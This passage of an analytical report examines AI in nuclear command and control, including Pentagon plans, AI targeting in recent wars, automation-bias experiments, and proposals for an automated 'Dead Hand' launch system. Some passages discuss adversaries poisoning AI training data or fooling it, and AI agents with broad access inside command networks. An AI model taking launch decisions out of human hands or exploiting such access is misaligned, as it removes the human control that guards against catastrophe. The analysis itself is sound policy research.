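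Outsiders cannot check that record. But nuclear planners choose most targets in peacetime, when analysts have days or months to recheck an image. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop worried more about AI that supports rapid decisions than about AI whose output people have time to check.

During a crisis, however, AI could help planners prepare much faster a strike that was not among the president's preplanned options. This would give the president more choices, including smaller strikes, but it would also remove a delay in which someone might have talked the president out of striking.

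Long describes how a government could gradually come to rely on an AI adviser without ever formally considering whether it wanted one. American presidents already have a decision aid, a binder of reference material known as the Black Book. Officials might put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to other databases. The tablet might next provide information that the president seemed to want but had not asked for, and later recommend courses of action with arguments for and against each. Long considers each change potentially reasonable, although each is probably riskier than the one before.

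AI could also help orders get through after an attack has damaged radio links and landlines, because software might find a surviving path to a submarine or missile field faster than people could. Hays places automatic rerouting in the middle of his risk scale because it might accidentally leave out an important official and so change who is really in command.

Specialists worry least about using AI for maintenance. Long calls the risks modest or negligible, and suggests that AI agents could help keep cryptographic keys and software up to date. That assessment is reasonable for predicting when an antenna will fail. It is less reasonable for cryptographic keys, which are one of the strongest barriers against intruders, because an agent assigned only to routine upkeep could still have access to them.

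### What Strategic Command wants from AI

US Strategic Command's missions include NC3 operations, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He asked for data scientists and saw an opportunity to bring machine learning into the design of nuclear systems, but promised that people would stay in control. He had earlier mentioned secure communications as a possible use of AI.

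Mishra and Reiner contrast this with the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy, which did not mention AI, and conclude that integration is gaining momentum. Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has spoken about AI more generally. He told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that AI and autonomous weapons were among the technologies changing the character of war, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. At Strategic Command's symposium that summer, he listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems alongside the modernisation of NC3, according to Salem, in *STRATCOM*, but this does not establish that the AI is going into NC3.

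Scharre and Depp say nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command. The department is focusing on intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work. Hays likewise finds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI at the critical decision points of NC3. Scharre and Depp's assessment is probably a better guide to where effort is going now than commanders' statements, which describe what the commanders would like.

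Old equipment is one reason for the slow pace. The 2025 workshop found that much of American NC3 is not modern enough to run AI. Participants with government experience said that few officials want to take chances. Both obstacles may weaken as the Pentagon replaces old parts. The government expects to spend nearly $1 trillion over a decade to operate, sustain and modernise the whole nuclear arsenal. Engineers could design the new command systems to accommodate AI or to exclude it, but the workshop found no agreed American guidance for that choice.

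The workshop's background paper warns that AI may also enter NC3 without anyone choosing it, as ordinary computing comes to depend on AI. For example, a contractor might update a commercial product that happens to contain a machine-learning component. The Pentagon is also building a network, CJADC2, to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the armed services. It is meant for conventional war, but Hays considers its tools for detecting threats and sharing data directly relevant to nuclear forces.

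Strategic Command's aims are hardest to reconcile with outside advice on the question of speed. One panellist at the Federation's 2026 roundtable argued that slowness can be useful in a nuclear crisis, because diplomacy through human channels takes time and allows restraint. It is unclear from Cotton's statement whether "accelerate" means giving a president the facts sooner, leaving more time to think, or reaching a decision sooner.

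### Russia and China

Very little is public about AI in Russian nuclear command. Analysts write mostly about Perimeter, the Soviet system that left a launch decision to officers in a bunker. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with the former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi and the former State Department official Chris McGuire, says that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. Long explains that automation might appeal to some governments because a leader who trusts neither a successor nor the generals could see a machine as a safer heir. These arguments concern motive and don't establish what Russia has installed.

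The evidence on China is almost as thin. Two academic specialists briefed the 2025 workshop. Its report describes a general belief, based on little public information, that China is moving towards "intelligent" warfare under a more centralised command. Some participants thought China was enlarging its arsenal because it feared for the survival of its forces. American AI that could find mobile missile launchers in satellite images would increase that fear, although China might use AI to track the searchers and hide its launchers better. The report also suggests that adoption could be slower because President Xi Jinping, who has concentrated power in himself, would need to trust a machine's judgement before relying on it.

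According to the workshop report, China and the United States each assume that the other is combining AI with nuclear weapons. Secrecy makes these assumptions hard to correct. If one side wrongly believed that the other had connected its missiles to an automatic warning system, it might act sooner in a crisis. Shanahan thinks that even the perception of such a connection could be destabilising.

### AI in Iran, Gaza and Ukraine

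Conventional forces use AI far more openly. In the 2026 American and Israeli war against Iran, the US military used it to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which made targeting much faster, according to Agahi. Scharre and Depp call Iran the most notable recent case of AI supporting intelligence analysis and planning. The campaign killed Iran's supreme leader and many senior commanders.

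Agahi connects this use of AI with a strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. She presents the strike as a warning about acting on assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. An analyst working from old records can make the same error, so the deaths alone do not show that software chose the target. Only a detailed account of how the school came to be on a target list could show whether the error came from software or an analyst.

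Israel used Gospel to process battlefield data and recommend targets, and Lavender to identify people as possible targets. Ukraine's Delta platform combines drone footage, electronic signals and maps into a picture that units share. Mishra and Reiner use these examples to show how far military AI has moved towards recommending actions. In their account, people still receive each system's output and decide what to do.

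Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war could not test whether a losing leader would turn to them, which is the last step of the conventional-war route. The war does make an earlier step more plausible, because a nuclear-armed government that watched AI-assisted strikes quickly kill another country's leaders has more reason to fear the same attack. It might respond by letting officers launch without its approval or by automating retaliation. There is no public evidence that any government has yet done either because of the war.

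The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the same methods are coming to nuclear forces through "left of launch" operations, which try to stop missiles before they take off. AI would help predict a launch and find targets to attack to prevent it. The magazine infers where programmes are heading from government documents, contracts and commanders' statements. If it is right, a mistaken prediction could lead the United States to attack an adversary's nuclear forces first, even if AI had no control over American missiles.

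Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reports that Correll, the officer responsible for American nuclear forces, warned in August 2026 that commanders should expect any conflict to spread far beyond the battlefield, partly because of AI. He was talking about information as much as weapons, but he evidently does not regard regional wars as safely separate from his own work.

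### Strikes on nuclear-related sites

Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, has said that India struck nuclear-related infrastructure in 2025. The claim is defensible if "nuclear-related" is read broadly. During four days of fighting in May, India hit Nur Khan, a Pakistani air base close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. India denied hitting Kirana Hills, a suspected nuclear storage area, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said there had been no radiation release. This does not establish that India damaged nuclear weapons or the means of commanding them.

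Indian officers later said that the army had used AI tools to combine intelligence during the fighting. There is no public evidence that those tools selected Nur Khan as a target, so the strike does not show that AI caused an attack near nuclear command. It is evidence that conventional attacks near nuclear command are dangerous even without AI.

In June 2025, Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to attack Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes. People had chosen the targets and spent more than a year planning the operation. The attack shows that partly autonomous weapons can already reach a nuclear power's strategic forces. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which counts against the idea that any such attack must lead to nuclear use, although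 the raid did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate.

### Which routes are open now

Based on public evidence, giving an AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons remains hypothetical. In the United States, crews carry out launches by hand. The government would have to remove or bypass them, and nobody has announced a plan to do so. The largest unknown is what Russia has done to its Perimeter system since Soviet times.

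AI can already influence nuclear decisions through the advice leaders receive, but mostly slowly. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know that AI helped produce what they are reading. An analyst could use a language model to summarise reports of troop movements, and another could put the summary into a briefing that reaches a president with no sign that a model was involved. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A mistake of this kind could mislead a government over days, during which people would have many chances to catch it. AI could cause a faster failure, misreading an attack while a president has minutes to respond, only if machine learning were built into the warning system itself. Companies and the Pentagon are working on that, but public sources do not confirm that it is in service.

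Militaries have done more to open the conventional-war route than any other. AI now speeds up targeting in real campaigns, and drones with some autonomy have hit nuclear-capable bombers. The flash-war argument depends on machines provoking each other in a loop, and that has not happened. Governments and commanders still decided on the campaigns in Iran and Ukraine.

The network-defense AI that Scharre and Depp mention may be the project most relevant to the intrusion route, even though it sounds the safest. Software that defends a network has to watch much of its traffic and may need the power to shut parts of it down. If this AI works that way, it could be among the first modern AI systems inside nuclear command networks, with broad access from the start. Participants in the 2025 workshop suggested physically isolating systems so that an AI agent could not spread from one to another. Isolation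 would help against an outside intruder, but less against a defensive agent that the operators had installed themselves.

None of these tools is publicly known to be an AGI. Mishra and Reiner left AGI out of their primer because the AI now entering NC3 consists of narrow tools for particular tasks. Hays thinks the command systems now being deployed will likely operate in an era of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If those systems last even half as long as the ones they replace, today's engineers are deciding how much access to give software that does not yet exist.

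## Experiments with people: trust in machine advice and fear of machine threats

American officials promise that a person will still approve any nuclear launch, however much AI contributes to the warnings and plans behind it. Human approval protects against a machine's mistake only if the person sometimes refuses. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. Researchers have tried to measure how well people catch such mistakes by giving them wrong advice from a machine and counting how many follow it.

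### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, can lead to errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By its account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

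Automation bias and algorithm aversion could each contribute to a mistaken nuclear launch. A warning crew with automation bias might pass on a false report of attack, while a frightened crew with algorithm aversion might overrule software that had correctly dismissed a false alarm. Teaching officers to distrust machines is therefore not enough. Petrov's doubts about his new satellite system helped in 1983 because the system happened to be wrong.

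Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If that holds for missile warning, operators would be least likely to question an error by a program that had been right every day for ten years.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

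*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants judged from a few visible features whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

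In most test rounds, participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep their first answer or switch. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was correct.

People with the least background in AI switched their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with a middling background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. The study measured background by combining familiarity with AI, practical experience and two quiz questions. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their account, people with no experience of AI are wary of it, and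 experts have learned when to check it.

Some of the advice was correct, so switching isn't necessarily a mistake, and the curve is better evidence of reliance on AI than of misplaced reliance. The top end of the curve is also based on only 25 participants, those who answered both quiz questions correctly.

Participants who had failed every practice round also switched answers after AI advice more often than those with perfect scores (more than a quarter of the time, compared with 18 per cent). This is discouraging for nuclear warning, because crews can practise on simulated attacks but have never seen a real one.

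The experiment did not test time pressure separately, because the harder rounds gave people less time and also obscured the aircraft more heavily. In those rounds, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice and about 4 points more often after advice from a human analyst. Difficulty seems to have made them rely more on both kinds of adviser, with no sign of a particular reliance on machines.

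### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had attended university. For the main comparison they used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The paper's unadjusted figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower mainly because they appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right.

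Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably much too high, because it seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer, agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds, which is close to the total number with AI advice (236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and the 44 per cent with AI advice would be about 519 rounds).

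The cadets' better performance is encouraging, but it's unclear what caused it. Kahn and colleagues suggest the cause was military training and education in AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. In their statistical model, neither background in AI nor practice scores made a significant difference. The cadets were also all at an American academy and took the survey in 2025, whereas the public sample came from nine countries in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

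Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as well tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. But the description did not indicate how accurate the advice was, because the researchers had chosen at random which advice would be correct. The cadets were trusting an assurance about testing, which would also accompany any AI installed in a nuclear warning centre.

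Results were broadly similar in other research on the American military. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, published in 2024 and 2025, in which military respondents trusted AI in principle but were conservative about how to use and supervise it. These findings don't guarantee that an officer would be free to exercise judgement, because commanders could write procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

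The aircraft task also could not measure errors of omission. These matter most for the intrusion route, where officers may have no alarm to question.

### A false nuclear warning

For an undergraduate thesis, a student put 113 people in a position closer to Petrov's. They read about five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. In each crisis they had 1 minute 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Some also received a risk assessment, manipulated by the student, that they believed came from an AI.

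After each of the first four crises, participants learned what North Korea had done. In the fifth, the indicators did not look alarming, but the supposed AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 per cent launched a strike, compared with 8.8 per cent of those with no AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI make one obvious mistake in an earlier crisis.

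These percentages correspond to about 11 launches in a group of 35 and 3 in a group of 34. The gap of 23 percentage points is therefore very uncertain, with a rough 95 per cent interval from 5 to 41. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so participants might have deferred to any adviser with a good record. About two-thirds of participants said they had no significant relevant expertise. Each participant also had both Petrov's job and the president's.

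Still, one visible failure brought launches back to about the level without AI, which suggests that instructors could train officers cheaply by showing them convincing examples of their own system being wrong. But officers who see enough false alarms may ignore a real warning, a risk that worried Defense Secretary Brown in 1980.

Wrong AI advice would normally have to mislead more than one person to cause a real launch. If two officers each independently accepted a wrong AI assessment 8.3 per cent of the time, both would accept it in about 0.7 per cent of cases. If the second officer heard only the first one's conclusion, the figure could stay close to 8 per cent. Human approval is still a real check, since most people in these experiments did not follow the wrong advice.

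### A threat carried out by a machine

These experiments assume that a government wants people to catch a machine's mistakes. A leader might instead want to remove human control to make a nuclear threat more believable.

Threats to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed state are hard to believe because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear bargaining, compared nuclear confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) that an automated launch system could have the same effect. Fear of retaliation would not stop a computer from launching, so an opponent could not count on it to back down.

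The participants were two samples of the British public and 117 members of parliament (MPs). In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, people keep control of the launch. In the other, Russian AI will launch automatically if its warning systems detect such an attack, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is on.

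Each member of the public in the first sample read one version of the threat, while the MPs read both in random order. The table shows the effect of automating the threat compared with leaving it under human control.

| Question | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is Russia to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacks? | Up 12.3 points (p < 0.001) | Up, statistically significant | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
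| Should Britain join the attack anyway? | "Strongly opposed" rose from 10.9% to 20%; overall shift significant (p < 0.05) | More opposition, not significant | Support down about 9 points (p ≈ 0.02) |
| How likely is Russia to use a nuclear weapon by accident? | Up over 13 points | Up, statistically significant | Up 1.6 points, not significant |

Estimated from the p-values, the 95 per cent interval for the 12.3-point effect should be no wider than about 5 to 20 points, and the interval for the MPs' 9-point shift would run from about 1 to 17 points. The MPs' shift amounts to about ten of them changing their answer.

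Only the first sample showed a clear effect on all three questions. Its participants also read the strongest wording, that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that line from the later experiments because a real system might include an override.

The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them less willing to fight without making them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in control and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. MPs might also have found it easier to explain to voters why they backed down if the threat was unprecedented. The experiment did not test either explanation, and with so few MPs the pattern could be partly due to chance.

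Making the threat explicit mattered more to the MPs than automating it. An earlier version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), also reports the MPs' answers to a vague warning that did not mention nuclear use. The MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at 34.3 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent after an explicit threat under human control and 39.1 per cent after an automated one. In their War on the Rocks article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz write that automation made threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. That claim fits the first public sample but is too strong for the MPs.

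### Automating a launch, or pretending to

Even so, a leader who believed the results from the public would have a reason to automate the threat, because it would add bargaining power during the crisis, before drawbacks such as larger enemy defence budgets appeared. In the first experiment, automating the threat did not significantly increase support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat alarmed people, automated or not. The system in this scenario protects an invasion, whereas Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand", was meant to guarantee retaliation.

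A leader could also falsely claim to have automated the launch. Opponents cannot easily inspect another country's launch software, and Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a claim could work if the target thinks it might be true. For example, if people gave the claim a 30 per cent chance of being true and the effect shrank in proportion, the 12.3-point increase would fall to about 4 points. A bluff would provide that smaller benefit without the risk of a computer starting a war. The experiments did not test this, because participants learned that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat.

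Bluffing would become less effective once opponents expected it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could make its claim more convincing with a demonstration, private messages or public statements that would be embarrassing to retract. But a convincing demonstration might require building much of a working system, so a government that began by bluffing could end up with a real one. An opponent that believed the bluff might also raise its own alert level or prepare to attack Russian command centres, as it would if the system were real. When Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in 2025, President Trump announced submarine movements and made no concession, although this was a public quarrel and the stakes were much lower than in an invasion.

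Automating a nuclear launch to make a threat more credible also conflicts with keeping people in control. If Russian officers could stop the launch, NATO might expect them to do so, and the threat would lose much of its force. A leader therefore has a reason to remove or hide the override. In the Estonian scenario, the system would launch when it detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. If it misidentified an aircraft, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003, it could launch a nuclear weapon before anyone had judged whether the attack was real.

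### From a survey to a crisis

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and cadets who finished it earned a small course bonus. No participant in any of these experiments faced real consequences for their answers. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Joshua Kertzer's analysis of 162 paired experiments, which found that political elites and the public usually respond similarly to experimental changes. That supports using ordinary people as stand-ins for officials in a survey, but it doesn't show that either group would behave the same way in a crisis.

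In real danger, officers might check a warning much more carefully because millions of lives could depend on it. But stress and too much information could also make them rely more on a machine, especially if it had worked well for years. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. If that applies to nuclear decisions, it should encourage restraint when a person must approve a launch, but discourage people from stopping a machine that will continue unless they intervene.

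Some people in real warning centres would probably also follow wrong machine advice, but the percentages from the experiments do not carry over. The results on automated threats are weaker evidence, because survey participants decided in minutes, while a prime minister facing Russia might take days and would have allies, intelligence staff and perhaps a direct line to Moscow.

A better test of warning crews would use serving officers at their normal consoles, with occasional wrong machine assessments hidden among months of correct ones. Some officers should receive the same wrong assessments from a human analyst, to show whether the problem was trust in machines or trust in advisers generally. Researchers could also give crews identical information but allow some three minutes and others ten, to measure the effect of time pressure.

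To study threats, teams of officials could play both sides of a crisis. The team making the threat would choose whether to automate its launch system, pretend to automate it, or keep people in control. The other team would see only what intelligence agencies could plausibly discover. Researchers have already run nuclear war games with experienced players. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a series, published by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in 2023, in which the players were military officers, government officials and academics. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command system chose to launch a nuclear attack.

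## Expert judgements on whether a state would hand a machine launch authority

The survey experiments on automated threats used a scenario in which the Russian government had already connected its missiles to a computer. Specialists disagree about whether any real government would do this. Much of the disagreement is about what leaders want and fear, so better technology alone would not settle it.

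### Why leaders might refuse

The guest essay *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that no government will let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, because using them is always a political decision and politicians do not give away the most important decision of their lives. It also argues that an elected leader who proposed this would face a public outcry, and that authoritarian leaders would be even less willing to do it. In China, the authority to launch rests with one man, who also leads the Communist Party.

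Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told ChinaTalk that in 2021, while working at the White House, he suggested a public promise not to let AI make nuclear decisions. Defense Department officials thought this was strange and wondered why anyone would want to let AI make them. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House official interviewed with him, pointed out that a government could have fed its war plan into a computer long ago, without modern AI. The United States instead designed its system around a president's judgement.

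In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Geist and Lohn (2018) also give a strategic reason not to hand a machine launch authority. Automatic retaliation might deter a surprise attack, but it does little to calm a crisis or force concessions from an adversary. American and Soviet leaders spent much of the Cold War on such problems.

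Nuclear forces also have less military need for automation than conventional ones. AI Frontiers notes that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, many of them moving. Planners aim nuclear weapons mostly at large targets chosen in advance, so a faster machine adds less. But American strategy also threatens mobile missile launchers, which Vaddi says may have moved since anyone last saw them.

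Some of the essay's other evidence is weaker. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of them for nuclear decisions. The study is useful evidence of what the military is buying, but a government would be unlikely to advertise a project to use AI for nuclear decisions. The essay also cites a finding that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time. Public distrust could stop a plan that voters knew about, but a government might keep it secret.

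Submarines are probably the best reason for a state not to automate launch decisions. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, notes that some American missile submarines are always at sea and suggests giving their commanders sealed letters, as Britain does. A country with such a force could still retaliate if it lost its leaders.

McGuire thinks better sensors and AI could make submarines detectable, and that the United States cannot count on their invulnerability even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi does not think submarines are close to becoming detectable, but says that even a 10 per cent increase in risk might change how the country deploys its forces. If McGuire is right, progress in AI could weaken one of the main reasons for keeping AI out of launch decisions.

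### Why a government might agree

Fear of a decapitating strike is the oldest motive for automation, and McGuire thinks it is much stronger in Russia than in the United States. He thinks Russia has an automated system because its leaders do not trust their people to use the weapons and because its military is less professional. American leaders expect officers to carry out a presidential order and have planned for the president's death, so he thinks automation would bring the United States substantial risk and little benefit.

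This seems to contradict AI Frontiers' claim that authoritarian leaders are the least likely to delegate. But a leader who trusts nobody may refuse to share power while alive and still want a machine to retaliate after his death. Soviet leaders faced this choice with Perimeter, and even they apparently left the last step to duty officers. Geist and Lohn mention Russian media accounts that Perimeter now uses some kind of AI, but these are weak evidence.

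A state might also automate because it fears losing its weapons. Russia and China rely heavily on mobile missiles, which AI might help the United States to find. In RAND's earlier modelling, this was very difficult. An attacker might need three large submarine-launched warheads with a ten-minute flight time even for a launcher whose position was known, because the launcher could drive away before they arrived. Geist and Lohn worry that the technology might work just well enough to frighten the targeted states.

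Rivalry is a less convincing motive. AI Frontiers describes leaders who see falling behind in AI as a total loss of power, and who would never accept a gap in AI like the one China accepts in warheads (about 600 against America's 3,700). Such leaders might take risks they would otherwise refuse, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's confident claim that none would delegate a launch. But the United States has known about Perimeter for decades and has not copied it. A launch system that reacts faster than a rival's gives no obvious advantage unless an attack would destroy its owner's forces.

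A state could also delegate launch authority without ever deciding to. Geist and Lohn thought direct machine control of American launchers unlikely, but expected AI to gain influence "eventually or gradually" over decisions about escalation and even launch. Austin Long gives the example of a president's tablet that slowly becomes an adviser. The political argument is weakest in such cases, because a long series of small technical changes may never give the public anything to protest.

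McGuire and Vaddi firmly oppose machine control of the first launch, but both can imagine machines having considerable freedom later in the same war. McGuire wants a person to make the initial decision but expects governments to delegate many later ones, potentially including some decisions to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi imagines a president approving a broad option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike their targets. He was thinking about 30 years ahead, and no American nuclear weapon works this way now.

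### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

Two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin, proposed automation in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019). They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were reducing warning time so much that a president might not be able to decide and send an order before the weapons landed. They quoted a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at about five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes between launch and impact.

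Lowther and McGiffin considered three conventional remedies. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place its own missiles close to adversaries, so that they faced the same danger and had a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin saw drawbacks in all three and offered a fourth option. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and an AI system would detect the attack, choose the matching response and direct the forces.

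This would go further than Perimeter, because the machine would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons. Field (2019), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Strangelove redux*, described the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. That is a fair account of the fourth option, although Lowther and McGiffin were more tentative about adopting it. They wrote that the country "may need" such a system, admitted that AI fails in many ways, and said their main concern was the loss of decision time.

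Their follow-up five years later, War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, is more definite about the design. After an election, the president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data and show the president the response closest to the earlier choice. In automatic mode, the system itself would match the attack to a response and authorise the launch. A president could switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the adversary, in the hope of encouraging restraint.

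Lowther and McGiffin oppose using general AI for this and say their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority. That is hard to reconcile with automatic mode, in which the president would have chosen the responses but software would decide whether an attack was happening and which scenario it matched. If the software wrongly detected an attack, nobody would have to approve the launch that followed. Manual mode is much safer, but a government that built it would also have most of what it needed for automatic mode.

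One proposal for preventing errors is to give each task to several differently designed algorithms and call in a person if they disagree. As with the officers in a two-person crew, this works well only if the algorithms make different mistakes. If they all learned from the same simulated attacks, one unusual reflection might cause all of them to err.

Requiring the algorithms to agree also slows the system down. If even one missed a real attack, the system would have to wait for a person, which is the delay it was built to avoid.

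#### Replies to the proposal

O'Brien argues that the new weapons have not changed very much. Avangard, a Russian glide vehicle, is launched on a rocket and then manoeuvres through the atmosphere. Over a long route it is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so he thinks it would give leaders more warning. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could destroy a port but could not reach Strategic Command, which is inland in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could hit Washington with little warning, but that danger has existed for decades.

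AI Frontiers also opposes automation but disagrees with O'Brien about glide vehicles, which it says can cut decision time to less than ten minutes by staying hidden until they are close. Both are probably partly right. American satellites should detect the rocket carrying the glider almost at once, as they would any large missile, but ground radars would have more trouble tracking the glider's lower, less predictable flight. A president would know early that something had been launched, but might wait longer for radar to confirm an attack and might not learn the target until near the end of the flight.

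A faster computer would not solve that problem. Software that depends on sensors cannot respond to a stealthy missile they have not detected. If the radars need more time to confirm a warning, an automatic system can save time only by acting without the confirmation.

O'Brien also argues that a machine's information would be least reliable when it mattered most, because an adversary would feed false data to American sensors before a war and attack the sensors and communication links once the war began. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that mastered the board game Go, but Go players can always see every piece on the board. O'Brien admits that people would struggle with such data too, but he argues that nobody has shown that a machine would do better, and that a system cautious enough to ignore doubtful data might not respond any faster than people.

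Automatic mode would be most dangerous if a president switched it on during a crisis, which is when Lowther and McGiffin intend it to be used. Geist and Lohn explain that states in a crisis often move nuclear forces to send signals, which makes it easier to misread an adversary's actions. They call the sort of massive automatic retaliation that might deter a surprise attack "a recipe for disaster" in these conditions.

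O'Brien prefers mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, which would give a president more time without removing people from the decision. Lowther and McGiffin make a stronger point when they complain that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and would have to learn during an attack. A president who had thought through the likely choices in peacetime would probably make better ones under pressure, but this preparation takes only meetings and exercises and does not require AI.

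### The RAND workshops of 2017

Geist and Lohn's report is based on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants. Nuclear specialists, AI researchers and officials discussed how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. They broadly agreed that advanced AI could increase the risk of nuclear war but disagreed about how. Geist and Lohn sorted the participants' views into three camps.

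"Complacents" thought that the tasks were too complex, and the data too poor, for AI to change much. They tended to believe that a computer could judge nuclear escalation better than people only if it were better than people at thinking in general. "Alarmists" thought that AI might manage some of these tasks but should have no part in nuclear war. Several participants had worked on earlier algorithms for related purposes and were left uneasy, partly because the programs could not consider the emotional and ethical sides of a decision.

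"Subversionists" worried that an adversary might hack the AI, corrupt its training data or behave in ways meant to mislead it. For example, an attacker that believed it had found a pattern of launches the AI would classify as harmless might strike, expecting no retaliation. The same weakness could sometimes reassure a country, which would worry less about losing its missiles if it knew how to fool the AI an enemy used to hunt them.

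The workshops spent more time on AI advisers than on machine launch. Some participants were certain that leaders would never let a computer influence a decision about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine becoming comfortable with it. Younger participants seemed more willing, though Geist and Lohn call this observation anecdotal. Participants agreed that the riskiest time would be just after AI gained a new ability, before anyone understood its limits.

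The workshops are now mainly of historical interest. Geist and Lohn concentrated on AI that remained worse than people in at least some respects. They gave little attention to superintelligence because they thought it would either save or destroy humanity, making nuclear policy trivial. The complacent view gives little reassurance about AGI because it assumes that no machine has general human ability. Geist and Lohn also suspected that their participants were unusually interested in AI safety, so the number of people in each camp is a poor guide to opinion in either field.

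### RAND's 2025 study of extinction

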